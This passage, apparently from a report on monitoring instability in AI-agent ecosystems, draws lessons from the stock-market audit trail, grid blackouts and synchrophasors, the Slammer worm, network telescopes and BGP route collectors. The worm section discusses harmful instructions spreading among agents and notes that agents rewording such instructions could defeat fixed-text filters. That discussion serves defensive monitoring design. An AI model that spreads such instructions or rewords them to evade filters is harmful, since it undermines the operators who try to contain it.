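| Step | Deadline | For a crash on 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms submit their reports | 8 a.m. on the next day | Friday 7 May |
| Regulators receive unprocessed data | 8 a.m. on the second day | Monday 10 May |
| Firms submit corrections | 8 a.m. on the third day | Tuesday 11 May |
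| Regulators receive corrected and linked data | 8 a.m. on the sixth day | Friday 14 May |

### Cost, privacy and the courts

The planners expected 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the system received 154 trillion events, or about 610 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated annual costs of $55.8 million, but the first budget for 2025 was $248 million. After savings, the 2025 budget fell to $188 million and the 2026 budget to $156 million. The revised 2025 budget is a little over one dollar per million events, not counting what firms spend preparing their reports.

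Some of the savings came from processing the record more slowly or keeping it for less time. The SEC relaxed the deadlines for linking orders and the rules for reprocessing late reports. In 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete data after three years, and options market makers' quotes, which are very numerous, after six months. It also asked whether firms could report less often than daily.

The original plan for the audit trail included customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. Because of privacy objections, the SEC removed the most sensitive items in 2020 and the names and addresses of US individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it ended the requirement to collect customer details and allowed the exchanges to delete those they already held.

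Regulators can still follow one customer across brokers through a code derived from the customer's tax number. The broker converts the number into another value, and a separate system converts that value again, so the audit trail never holds the number itself. Regulators have to ask the broker who the customer is. The method works less well for foreign customers, who may use different identity documents at different brokers and so receive several codes. An agent that can open new accounts at will would be even harder to follow.

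In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the rules for dividing the audit trail's costs between exchanges and brokers. The exchanges kept the system running on reserves until the SEC approved a new arrangement in March 2026, which industry groups challenged in court within days. Plaintiffs in a separate Texas lawsuit dispute the SEC's authority to require the audit trail at all, and in February 2026 the court put that case on hold until July.

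The SEC opened a full review of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in April 2026. The law firm Katten notes that the questions include whether to replace the system altogether. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from SIFMA, an association of brokers and banks, asks the SEC to run the system and pay for it from its own budget. SIFMA argues that the agency would then have more reason to limit what it collects.

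### Reconstruction and warning

The audit trail can be used to reconstruct a crash, but not to warn of one. In a repeat of the flash crash, the first reports would be due more than 17 hours after the selling began. Even instant reports would omit the futures market, where the crash started, because the audit trail covers only shares and options. The fastest protection during the crash came from the futures exchange's automatic pause, which needed data only on that exchange's own orders. The pause began after prices had started to collapse, and it could not protect shares trading elsewhere.

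Records compiled too slowly to warn of a crash can still help people develop a faster warning, because they can be used to test an indicator on ordinary days. Andersen and Bondarenko could count VPIN's false alarms only because they had every E-mini trade from the preceding 28 months. An agent ecosystem would need a similar archive before anyone could set a sensible alarm threshold, and the archive would have to go back far enough to include rare failures. Under the audit trail's new three-year limit, the detailed order records of a crash like that of 2010 could be gone before the next one.

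## The 2003 blackout and the synchronized sensors installed on the grid

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that it cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion. Power companies had to reconstruct the sudden collapse from many separate records. Over the following years, they built up a sensor network that sends measurements while operators can still act on them, whereas the Consolidated Audit Trail takes days to deliver corrected records.

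### What operators could see in 2003

The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in its control room froze, and no operator realized it for more than an hour. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. Chart recorders kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value. When the servers failed, automatic pages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server without checking with the operators that the alarms worked again.

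FirstEnergy lost three major lines in the hour after 15:05. Another failed at 16:05:57, and by 16:12 the cascade had split the region's grid into separate islands. Two other organizations had received signs of trouble.

| Organization | Data it received | Why the data did not help |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Valid measurements of its own grid | The alarms had stopped and the operators did not know |
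| Midwest ISO, which oversaw reliability in the region | Notices that FirstEnergy's circuit breakers had opened | Staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and missed the alarms |
| American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility | The state of lines it shared with FirstEnergy | It called FirstEnergy three times, but the operators there trusted their outdated information |

The companies also reported line failures to one another through a shared system. It had no deadline for reports, and some companies updated it only once a day.

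FirstEnergy's main problem was that its alarms had frozen while valid measurements kept arriving, so faster sensors would not have solved it. Without alarms, a failing grid looked the same as a calm one. The task force notes that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's did not do this. A monitoring system for agents could detect such a failure by regularly processing a test event and alerting staff if no alarm follows.

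Better sensors could also address infrequent measurements and the lack of a common clock. Conventional control systems typically take one measurement every two to four seconds, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI) Program Information*. Because many recorders were not synchronized, investigators had to work out the order of thousands of events before they could explain the cascade.

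### Measuring the same instant everywhere

The voltage on the North American grid is a wave that repeats 60 times a second. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) records the wave's height and its phase angle, which is how far the wave is through its cycle at a given instant. Satellite signals synchronize the units' clocks, so analysts can compare angles measured hundreds of kilometres apart. Engineers call these synchronized readings synchrophasors. The units commonly send 30 readings a second.

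The angle is useful because it shows how hard a connection is working. If two areas have voltages V₁ and V₂, and the lines between them have a combined reactance X (their resistance to alternating current), the power flowing between them is approximately

(V₁V₂/X) × sin(angle difference)

Suppose the angle difference is 20 degrees and half of the parallel lines fail. X doubles, so the same power now needs an angle of 43 degrees. The lines reach their limit at 90 degrees. An operator who recorded only the power flow would see no change, although the connection had lost much of its margin.

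This comparison depends on very accurate clocks. At 60 cycles a second, an error of one millisecond shifts the angle by about 22 degrees, nearly as much as losing half the lines does. An error of one microsecond shifts it by only 0.02 degrees. The stock market's audit trail allows brokers' clocks to be off by 50 milliseconds, which is three full cycles. Monitoring agents may not require microsecond accuracy, but their operators' clocks should differ by much less than the time one agent takes to react to another.

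### Swings that slow sampling hides

Groups of generators can swing against each other, somewhat like weights joined by springs. *Situational Awareness in Indian Power Grid using Synchrophasor Data* (2024) gives typical frequencies of 0.1 to 0.8 Hz (cycles per second) for swings between regions and 0.7 to 2 Hz for local ones.

Resolving a swing takes more than two readings per cycle, so a system can resolve only swings with frequencies below half its sampling rate. A system that takes one reading every four seconds has a limit of 0.125 Hz, so it misses most swings between regions and all local ones. Thirty readings a second raise the limit to 15 Hz.

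Swings above the limit can also appear in the data as slower swings. The table applies a four-second sampling interval to three oscillations described in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026).

| Oscillation | True frequency | Appearance at one reading every four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Western United States, August 1996 | 0.25 Hz | No swing, because every reading falls at the same point in the cycle |
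| Spain and Portugal, April 2025, first | 0.63 Hz | A swing about every 8 seconds instead of every 1.6 |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025, second | 0.2 Hz | A swing every 20 seconds instead of every 5 |

In 1996, an oscillation on the power lines between Oregon and California grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in 70 seconds and caused a blackout. Readings taken every four seconds could have shown anything from a steady value to a large drift, depending on where in the cycle they fell.

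Totals can also hide a cycle. If two companies' agents order too much and then too little from each other in a cycle that repeats every 30 seconds, each one-minute total covers two complete cycles, so the orders look constant.

### How long it takes to estimate damping

A swing that dies away follows the curve

A exp(−kt) cos(2πft)

where A is its initial size, f is its frequency and k is the recovery rate from the first section. Grid engineers usually quote the damping ratio, which for weakly damped swings is k/(2πf). At a ratio of 4%, each peak is 78% as high as the one before. At zero the swing continues indefinitely, and below zero it grows. The growth in 1996 corresponds to a ratio of about −4%.

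After a large disturbance, an analyst can fit this curve directly to the swing. Prony analysis, a common method, fits several such curves at once because a real grid swings at several frequencies. A few cycles of data may be enough, which means tens of seconds at 0.25 Hz.

Without a large disturbance, the analyst has to use the small fluctuations that customers cause as they switch equipment on and off. For a single swing and a record of length T, the relative error of the damping estimate is at best about

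√(recovery time/T)

An error of 20% therefore requires a record of 25 recovery times. The table gives the results for a swing of 0.25 Hz.

| Damping ratio | Recovery time | Data needed for an error of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 4% | 16 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 2% | 32 seconds | 13 minutes |

These are minimums, because real measurements contain errors and overlapping swings. The wait grows as stability declines, as it does in other systems near a transition.

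Damping can decline gradually as load grows. In a textbook model with four generators, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues raised the power flowing between two areas from 85 to 517 megawatts. The damping ratio fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, which lengthened the recovery time from about 5 to 12 seconds. This slower recovery is called critical slowing down, and a continuous estimate of damping could detect it if the load rose slowly enough.

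A line failure happens without such warning. In 1996, the loss of two lines reduced damping from about 8% to less than 4% and then to 2%. An estimate based on the previous 13 minutes would have mixed data from before and after the failures and made the grid look safer than it was.

### Who paid for the sensors and who gets the data

In 2009, North America had only 200 networked PMUs, all research-grade, according to the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI). The number later grew to almost 1,700, enough to cover nearly all of the high-voltage grid. An economic stimulus programme funded most of the new units, with $165 million in federal grants and matching money from industry. The grants also paid for data networks and common technical standards. Nachhaltig Wirtschaften's *Synchrophasor Applications for Wide Area* gives somewhat higher counts, from fewer than 500 units in 2009 to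 nearly 2,000 about six years later.

NASPI began in 2006 as a collaboration of utilities, equipment makers, researchers and the Department of Energy. T&D World's *EPRI to Coordinate Advanced Electric Grid Monitoring and Control Initiative* reports that the department and NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, paid for NASPI's meetings and work.

The owners of power lines and power plants also own the sensors. NASPI's *PMUs and synchrophasor data flows* describes how local and regional computers collect the readings and how the owners share them with reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across company borders. Midwest ISO was a reliability coordinator in 2003. NERC drew up a data-sharing agreement for the participants, and T&D World's *NERC and CAISO Sign Data Sharing Agreement* reports that the agreement would also cover more than 800 units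 still to be installed. Western utilities built their own secure network to exchange the data.

Outside researchers had a harder time getting the data. TCIPG's *Synchrophasor Data Quality*, a summary from a research project on grid security, describes how the project negotiated a non-disclosure agreement with one transmission company to obtain a year of records from just over 100 sensors. It also reports that operators widely complained of missing and unreliable data.

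Grid data may be easier to share than agent data. A voltage reading from a major line contains nothing about individual customers, but a message between agents may contain personal details or business plans. Agent operators could avoid part of this problem by sharing only the number of messages and when they were sent.

### Two oscillations before the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected 55 million people, according to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026). An expert panel of grid operators and regulators investigated under European law and published its final report on 20 March 2026. The table combines the panel's findings with the times of the earlier oscillations.

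| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | A small oscillation of 0.2 Hz |
| 12:03 to 12:07 | A large oscillation of 0.63 Hz |
| 12:19 to 12:21 | A large oscillation of 0.2 Hz |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | Plants producing another 1,655 megawatts disconnect |
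| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first large oscillation began half an hour before the collapse. Operators reduced exports to France, changed the settings of a direct-current link to France and put 11 more lines into service. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that damping rose from near zero to about 6% at 12:08, and from near zero to about 4% after the second oscillation.

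Synchronized data probably influenced these decisions. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) mentions control-centre algorithms that look for oscillations in PMU data, and readings every two to four seconds could not have resolved a swing of 0.63 Hz. The link is weaker in other cases. An oscillation in the eastern United States in April 2026 stopped when a disconnected line returned to service, but Venkatasubramanian and colleagues do not say that sensor data prompted the reconnection. The damping estimates for the 1996 blackout come from archived measurements, so they served only to explain it afterwards.

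It is less clear how well the Spanish measures worked. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) analysed data from 74 points on the grid. The institute found damping close to zero during the oscillations and concluded that the measures were relatively ineffective. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with plants on the affected grid, paid for the review.

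This evidence is weak for the first oscillation. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) summarizes the panel's finding that a power converter was driving the swing. A device that keeps pushing at a fixed rhythm holds a swing at a constant size, so a standard estimate gives zero damping even if the grid would recover well without it. The later rise in estimated damping to 6% may mean only that the converter had stopped pushing. A scheduled task that makes thousands of agents act every ten seconds could mislead an observer in the same way.

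EPRI's stronger argument is that oscillations kept returning throughout the morning, so the measures had not removed their cause. EPRI also notes that the French operator told the European coordination centre about the first oscillations, but that no immediate action followed.

### A different kind of instability

The oscillations had died down by 12:21, and rising voltage caused the blackout 12 minutes later. Many power plants help keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. When such a plant disconnects, the voltage rises at nearby plants, and their protection equipment may then disconnect them too.

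The measures taken to damp the oscillations had made this more likely. Operators had added lines and reduced the power flowing through them, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, describes the damping measures as successful and the resulting voltage as still within the operating range. Someone watching only the damping would have thought the grid was recovering.

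A different indicator, voltage variability, did change. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that it began to increase at about 09:00, more than three hours before the collapse, and became significant shortly after 10:30. EPRI considers large, fast voltage changes a precursor of instability, but it also describes high voltage as a persistent problem in Spain, with limits exceeded repeatedly in earlier years. Without a count of similar mornings that ended normally, nobody can say how many false alarms this indicator would have raised.

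The main grid's voltage also didn't show how close some plants were to disconnecting. Protection equipment often measures voltage inside a plant's own network, where it can be too high even when the main grid's voltage is acceptable. Just before the plants near Granada disconnected, the main grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435. Agent operators may have similar hidden thresholds, such as a spending cap that stops an agent before any shared measurement looks unusual.

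Once the voltage began to rise out of control, operators could not respond in time. They switched Spain's shunt reactors, which lower voltage, by hand, and at 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Software that simulates the effects of possible failures typically runs every five or ten minutes, according to EPRI, so rapid manual switching can also make its results out of date.

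### Records that arrived late or never

Installing synchronized sensors did not give the investigators a complete record. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that the Portuguese and French grid operators supplied their data on time, but that data from other companies in Spain was harder to obtain. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) could announce only in mid-July, 11 weeks after the blackout, that all parties had provided data.

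WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not identify why several plants had disconnected before the blackout because their owners had no fault recordings. Some clocks were also too inaccurate to establish the order of events in the final seconds. The panel had to estimate some losses of generation in parts of the grid that the main operator could not observe, and it warned that its timeline might omit other losses.

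Outside analysts had even less data. NREL, a US national laboratory, used two hours of frequency data from sensors across Europe, but the sensors close to the disturbance were offline.

The smallest generators were the hardest to observe. For rooftop solar panels and other units below one megawatt, the investigating panel had to rely partly on data from one company that supplies inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. EPRI reports that after a blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid owner went door to door to collect logs from thousands of inverters. If many small operators run AI agents, investigators could also have to collect logs from one operator at a time, and they may not know who the operators are.

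### What agent ecosystems lack

A modest number of sensors can cover a large grid because all generators in a connected region turn in step. This is why the oscillations of April 2025 were visible across Europe. Two companies' agents are not physically linked the way generators are, so a normal message rate at one company may be no evidence about the other.

Engineers also know the grid's equations well enough to test countermeasures before using them. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues took a model of the western grid that reproduces the 1996 blackout and removed each of three lines between Oregon and California in turn. Removing either of two lines lowered damping from 4.8% to about 2%, but removing the third lowered it to −4.1%, which made the modeled grid unstable. No comparable model exists for an agent ecosystem, so its operators would not know in advance which connections they could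 safely cut.

Grid operators are also few, and they know their neighbours. After an oscillation in December 2016, the Spanish and French operators studied the event together and strengthened the plan for damping such oscillations. Operators of AI agents, by contrast, may not know who runs the agents that theirs deal with, and those other operators can change from day to day.

Regulation also helped. The 2003 task force called most urgently for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties, and European law already provided for an expert panel before the 2025 blackout. Even with this legal mandate, the panel struggled to obtain records from companies other than the main grid operators. In an agent ecosystem, most of the records would belong to such companies.

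Synchronized clocks are the easiest part of the grid's sensor system to copy, because each operator can install them without anyone else's consent. Choosing what to measure is harder. Grid engineers knew from the power equation that the phase angle reflects how close a connection is to its limit, but nobody has yet identified a comparable quantity for a population of agents.

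## The Slammer worm and internet observatories: warning time against response time

In the last 38 seconds before the Iberian blackout, the voltage rose faster than operators could switch equipment by hand. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer similarly spread faster than network administrators around the world could respond by hand. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Researchers recorded Slammer's spread, estimated how soon sensors could detect such worms, and simulated how fast and how widespread a response would have to be.

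### How Slammer spread

Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software for which a patch already existed. Each infected computer sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that the worm fitted into one 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so a computer could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. The earlier Code Red worm had to wait for an answer from each address it tried.

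| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Probes per second from each infected computer | 5 to 10 | About 4,000 |
| Doubling time at the start | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Computers infected | About 360,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Duration of the main spread | About 14 hours | About 10 minutes |

The doubling time for Slammer comes from Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. A simple model gives nearly the same figure. The internet's standard address system has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. If N computers are vulnerable and each infected one sends r probes a second, the infected share i grows according to

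rate of change of i = βi(1 − i), with β = rN/2³²

For 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 vulnerable computers, β is 0.07 per second, which means a doubling time of ten seconds.

At the measured rate, the worm would spread from one computer to 75,000 in just over 16 doublings, or about 2.3 minutes. Slammer reached its peak of more than 55 million probes a second after about three minutes. By then it had clogged so many networks that it was slowing its own spread. It contained no destructive instructions, but the traffic alone disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre.

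Moore and colleagues measured the spread by counting probes arriving at several networks and scaling up the result. Together, their monitors covered about one address in 16,000. The best record came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged every packet, but it stopped temporarily after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The other records were too imprecise over such short periods.

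The monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but their data could not show when each computer became infected or where the outbreak began.

### Detection with unused addresses

A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that receives traffic but contains no computers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so any traffic is suspicious. In *Network Telescopes*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004) calculated how quickly a telescope detects a computer that sends probes at random.

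If the telescope covers a share p of all addresses, it receives one probe in every 1/p on average. A computer that sends r probes a second therefore reaches it after an average of

1/(pr) seconds

At r random probes per second, the first probe reaches a telescope covering 1/256 of all addresses after 256/r seconds on average. It arrives within that time in 63% of cases, and within three times that long in 95%.

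| Addresses in the telescope | Share of all addresses | Average time to detect 10 probes a second | Average time to detect 4,000 probes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 1/256 | 26 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 65,536 | 1/65,536 | 1.8 hours | 16 seconds |
| 256 | 1/16.8 million | 19 days | 70 minutes |

These times apply to a worm that chooses its targets at random. Some worms more often target addresses close to the infected computer. Others could start from a list of known vulnerable machines, and would send nothing to unused addresses while working through it. Telescopes can also miss brief activity. A computer that sends only ten random probes has less than a 4% chance of reaching even the largest telescope in the table.

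Spread among AI agents is probably usually targeted, because agents find each other through directories, shared platforms and earlier contacts. Operators could list decoy agents that no legitimate task requires and monitor messages to them, much as internet observatories monitor unused addresses. Some agents would contact the decoys innocently while exploring a directory, so a single message would be weaker evidence than a probe to an unused address.

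### Estimating growth from early counts

Telescopes also receive stray traffic from faulty or misconfigured computers, so a rise in the count does not prove that a worm is spreading. In *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003) therefore looked for steady exponential growth. Counts of 200, 220 and 242 in successive seconds fit this pattern because they grow by 10% each time, whereas a burst of 200, 500 and 210 grows by 150% and then falls by 58%.

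The method starts when the count exceeds twice its usual level for three intervals in a row. It then uses a Kalman filter, a standard technique, to update an estimate of the growth rate with every new measurement. If the estimate settles around a positive value, the method reports a worm.

Zou and colleagues tested this in simulations with monitors on about a million addresses. For a worm like Code Red, measured once a minute, the estimate settled after more than three hours, when 1% to 2% of vulnerable computers were infected. For a worm like Slammer, measured once a second, it settled after 45 seconds, when about 1% were infected. If the simulated Slammer had been measured once a minute, it would have infected most of its targets by the third count.

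Because nobody knows a new worm's speed in advance, Zou and colleagues suggest recording the exact time of every probe and running several estimators at different intervals.

They also corrected a bias in counting infected computers, many of which have not yet reached a monitor. If C is the number detected so far and q is the chance that an infected computer reaches a monitor during one interval, the true number is approximately

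C + (new detections in the next interval)/q

For example, if 1,000 computers have been detected, 200 more appear in the next interval and q is 0.1, about 3,000 were infected. When q is very small, random variation in the new detections makes the estimate unreliable. An observer with access to some of an ecosystem's agents could use the same correction to estimate how many have adopted a harmful instruction, if it knows the chance of detection.

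Every simulation contained a worm, so the results give no false alarm rate. Zou and colleagues also had no background traffic data for Slammer, so they used rough figures from Code Red.

### Usable lead time

Detecting a worm at 1% is useful only if there is enough time left to stop it. The usable lead time is

time from first detectable sign to harm − window − computation − decision − action

Decision and action together are the response latency. A negative result means that the warning comes too late to prevent the harm.

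The table applies this to the simulated Slammer, where the harm occurs when half the vulnerable computers are infected. The monitors would receive their first probes almost immediately. In the simple model, infections rise from 1% to half of the vulnerable computers in 49 seconds. The human response time is how long many sites took to begin blocking the real worm. The automatic response time of ten seconds is an assumption.

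| | Human response | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| First sign to harm | 94 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Window and computation | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Decision and action | About 1 hour | 10 seconds |
| Usable lead time | −59 minutes | 39 seconds |

If the automatic response worked everywhere, it would stop the worm after it had infected about 2.5% of vulnerable computers. Every seven seconds of further delay would roughly double that share.

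More sensors would do little to help people respond to a worm as fast as Slammer. A telescope that monitors ten times as many addresses receives the same number of probes 3.3 doublings earlier, which is two hours earlier for Code Red but only 28 seconds earlier for Slammer.

Growth from 1% to half takes 6.6 doublings. People who need an hour to respond can therefore prevent this harm only if the doubling time is longer than about nine minutes. For Code Red, the same growth took about four hours, which was still too short for the usual remedy of installing patches, because most computers took 16 days to be patched.

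### How fast and how widely containment must act

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated two ways of containing a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable computers and each infected computer sending ten probes a second. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected. Content filtering blocks packets that contain the worm's code, wherever they come from. They counted a worm as contained if, in 95% of runs, it infected no more than 1% of vulnerable computers within 24 hours.

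Even if every computer took part, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes. In the model, an infected computer finds a new victim every 1/β seconds, which is 20 minutes for this worm. If the system blocks that computer sooner, the computer infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out, as a burst of retries does when each failure causes fewer than one more. Each computer infected with Slammer initially found about seven victims a minute, so blacklisting would have had to react within about nine seconds.

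A telescope may monitor too few addresses for blacklisting to contain a worm, even if infected computers are blocked as soon as they are detected. A random probe is as likely to reach any one monitored address as any one vulnerable computer. With N vulnerable computers and m monitored addresses, an infected computer therefore finds an average of N/m victims before its first probe reaches the telescope. For 360,000 vulnerable computers and 65,536 monitored addresses, the average is 5.5 victims, regardless of the worm's speed. By the same reasoning, if each infected agent were blocked when it contacted a decoy, the decoys would have to outnumber the vulnerable agents to contain the spread, unless infected agents were more likely to contact any one decoy than any one vulnerable agent.

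Content filtering could take up to two hours to take effect, because one description of the worm is enough to stop every copy, but it had to take effect within about two minutes against a worm that sent 1,000 probes a second. Slammer spread almost as fast as that worm would have, because its higher probe rate largely made up for its smaller number of targets.

Content filtering loses its advantage if every copy looks different. A language-model agent can reword an instruction each time it passes the instruction on, so a filter that looks for fixed text would probably fail. Operators might have to block agents by their behaviour instead, which, like blacklisting, would leave them much less time to respond.

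The simulations also covered cases where only some networks filter. The table shows the results for the Code Red-like worm with content filtering after two hours.

| Networks that filter | Vulnerable computers infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks | More than 25% |
| The 20 best-connected internet providers | Less than half |
| The 40 best-connected internet providers | Less than 5% |

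Providers carry traffic between other networks, so a few dozen of them could block more of the worm's paths than thousands of customer networks could. But even the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infection below 18% if the worm sent 100 probes a second, however fast they reacted.

Filtering with small gaps slows exponential growth but doesn't stop it. If filters block a random 99% of the probes from a worm that doubles every 90 seconds, the worm still doubles every two and a half hours, or nearly ten times a day. In an agent ecosystem, a few large model providers might be able to block most harmful messages, but agents running on other companies' models could keep spreading them. The slower growth would at least give people time to find those agents.

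### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm takes up some of people's time if they check every alarm, but an automatic response to one blocks legitimate traffic before anyone can check it.

Blocking Slammer disrupted unusually little other traffic because few important services needed the network port it used. Moore and colleagues warn that if it had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Operators of agents would face the same problem if a harmful instruction spread through the messages that agents use for their normal work.

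A detector that checks for an outbreak every second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks will give one about every 12 days. If a real outbreak happens once a year, that is about 31 false alarms for each outbreak. Automatic blocking is then worthwhile only if a false block does less than 1/31 of the damage that a correct block prevents. An attacker could also raise the number of false alarms per outbreak by contacting decoys to trigger blocks.

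Slowing traffic down can do less harm than blocking it. Moore and colleagues describe a proposal to limit how often each computer may contact new addresses. If every computer had this limit, it could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten with little effect on most legitimate traffic. With a tenfold slowdown, Slammer would have taken about nine minutes instead of 56 seconds to grow from 1% to half of its targets. That could be enough time for someone on duty to approve a prepared block, though not for many companies to agree on one. A short trading halt likewise limits the damage while people decide what to do.

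An operator could apply such a limit to the messages agents send to unfamiliar agents. It would hinder agents whose job is to find new suppliers or customers more than those that always work with the same partners.

### Collecting routes from volunteers

Unlike telescopes, which receive traffic by chance, another kind of internet observatory depends on volunteers. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach. *BEAR* (2025) explains that BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements. A network can therefore announce addresses that belong to someone else and attract their traffic, by mistake or in a deliberate hijack.

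Two public projects, RouteViews and the RIPE Routing Information Service (RIS), run computers called route collectors. Volunteer networks send their routes to a collector as they would to a neighbouring network. Each volunteer is a vantage point, a place from which an observer can see some of the interactions. *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025) reports that the projects typically save complete snapshots every few hours and changes every few minutes, and also provide nearly live feeds. The saved files would be too slow to detect a worm like Slammer, but they can reveal a false route that lasts for days.

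In January 2026, RouteViews received complete routing tables from 277 networks, about 20% more than a year earlier (APNIC, *All the new things*, 2026). By June it had 55 collectors (Paeps, *The RouteViews Project*, 2026).

### What partial coverage hides

The chance of observing a false route depends mainly on how far it spreads. If one network in a hundred accepts it, 277 randomly chosen vantage points have a 94% chance of including at least one of those networks. If one in a thousand accepts it, the chance falls to 24%.

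*Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) looked for hijacks that are especially hard to observe. A network that rejects false routes may still pass traffic to a neighbour that accepts them. Its traffic may then go to the wrong place even though its own routing table looks normal. The study used data from more than 370 vantage points, but over 40% of the hijacks it found were visible from only one.

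Removing 20 randomly chosen vantage points hid 22% of these hijacks on average and 55% in the worst case. Only 50 vantage points had revealed any of the hijacks, so a loss this large would make sense if the 20 came from those 50. The other 320 or so revealed none, so the total number of vantage points greatly overstates the coverage.

Partial coverage matters less for other questions. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026), which studied address blocks with invalid route announcements, left out up to 22 of 53 collectors. With 22 left out, 94% of the address blocks lost at least one visible path in a typical trial, but only 1.6% lost a visible origin, meaning a network that claimed to be the origin of the route. Similarly, a few vantage points in an agent ecosystem might be enough to identify most of the operators, but not to reconstruct which agents passed messages to each other.

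The value of a new vantage point therefore depends on what it adds to the existing ones. According to APNIC, RouteViews now checks whether it already receives a volunteer's routes from elsewhere. It looks for well-connected networks that can send complete routing tables, especially from regions where it has little coverage. Most of the eight collectors it added in 2025 were in places where it had none before.

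RouteViews also rejects hobby networks and disconnects volunteers whose equipment threatens the stability of its platform. This is reasonable for an archive that has to keep working, since a single faulty network can send enough updates to noticeably increase storage use. But the same rule could remove the most informative data from an instability monitor. A monitor of agents could store only message counts from a very noisy operator instead of disconnecting it.

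### Who pays for the observatories

Anyone can use RouteViews data for free, including companies that build commercial products on it. Paeps asks companies that profit from the data to contribute to the project's costs. The University of Oregon hosts RouteViews, and its supporters in 2025 included the US National Science Foundation, Amazon, Google, Verisign and several internet organizations. RouteViews and RIS coordinate their work so that each can partly replace the other if data goes missing.

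Public money often comes as fixed-term grants. CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego, has National Science Foundation funding from October 2025 to September 2028 for its *Routing Operations Observational Technology* project. The project will build a routing observatory for American research and education networks.

Telescopes have a different cost problem, because unused addresses have become scarce and valuable. CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope* describes a telescope that covered one in every 256 addresses. Degen, Kempen and colleagues, in *Through a Smaller Lens*, report that it has shrunk by 34% in ten years, to 10.9 million addresses, or about one in 394. A telescope run by Merit, another American network organization, has shrunk by 96%.

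Smaller telescopes can make up for some of the loss by observing for longer. The San Diego telescope needed at least five minutes to receive traffic from a tenth of the internet's networks, Merit's needed two hours, and a Dutch one with 66,300 addresses needed 12 hours. A delay of hours is acceptable for studying persistent activity but too long for an outbreak that is over in ten minutes.

Storage and computing are expensive too. One week of compressed data from San Diego took up 20.4 terabytes. For much of their analysis, Degen and colleagues used only one randomly chosen hour from each day, so they would probably have missed a short outbreak.

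RouteViews began in 1995 because network operators wanted to see how their own route announcements looked from outside, and networks that volunteer data still benefit from that view. They reveal relatively little by taking part, since they already announce routes to their neighbours. Agent operators might want a similar outside view of how their agents affect others.

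## Tracing software applied to AI agents: what the records contain

Internet observatories record traffic from outside, but a company that runs AI agents can also record what happens inside its own systems. It can do this with distributed tracing, which follows one request through every program that works on it. Engineers developed this method long before these agents existed. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) attributes the method's vocabulary to Dapper, a system Google described in a 2010 paper. Engineers use traces mainly to find out why a request failed or took too long, which is a different task from detecting whether a whole population of agents is becoming unstable.

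### Following one request

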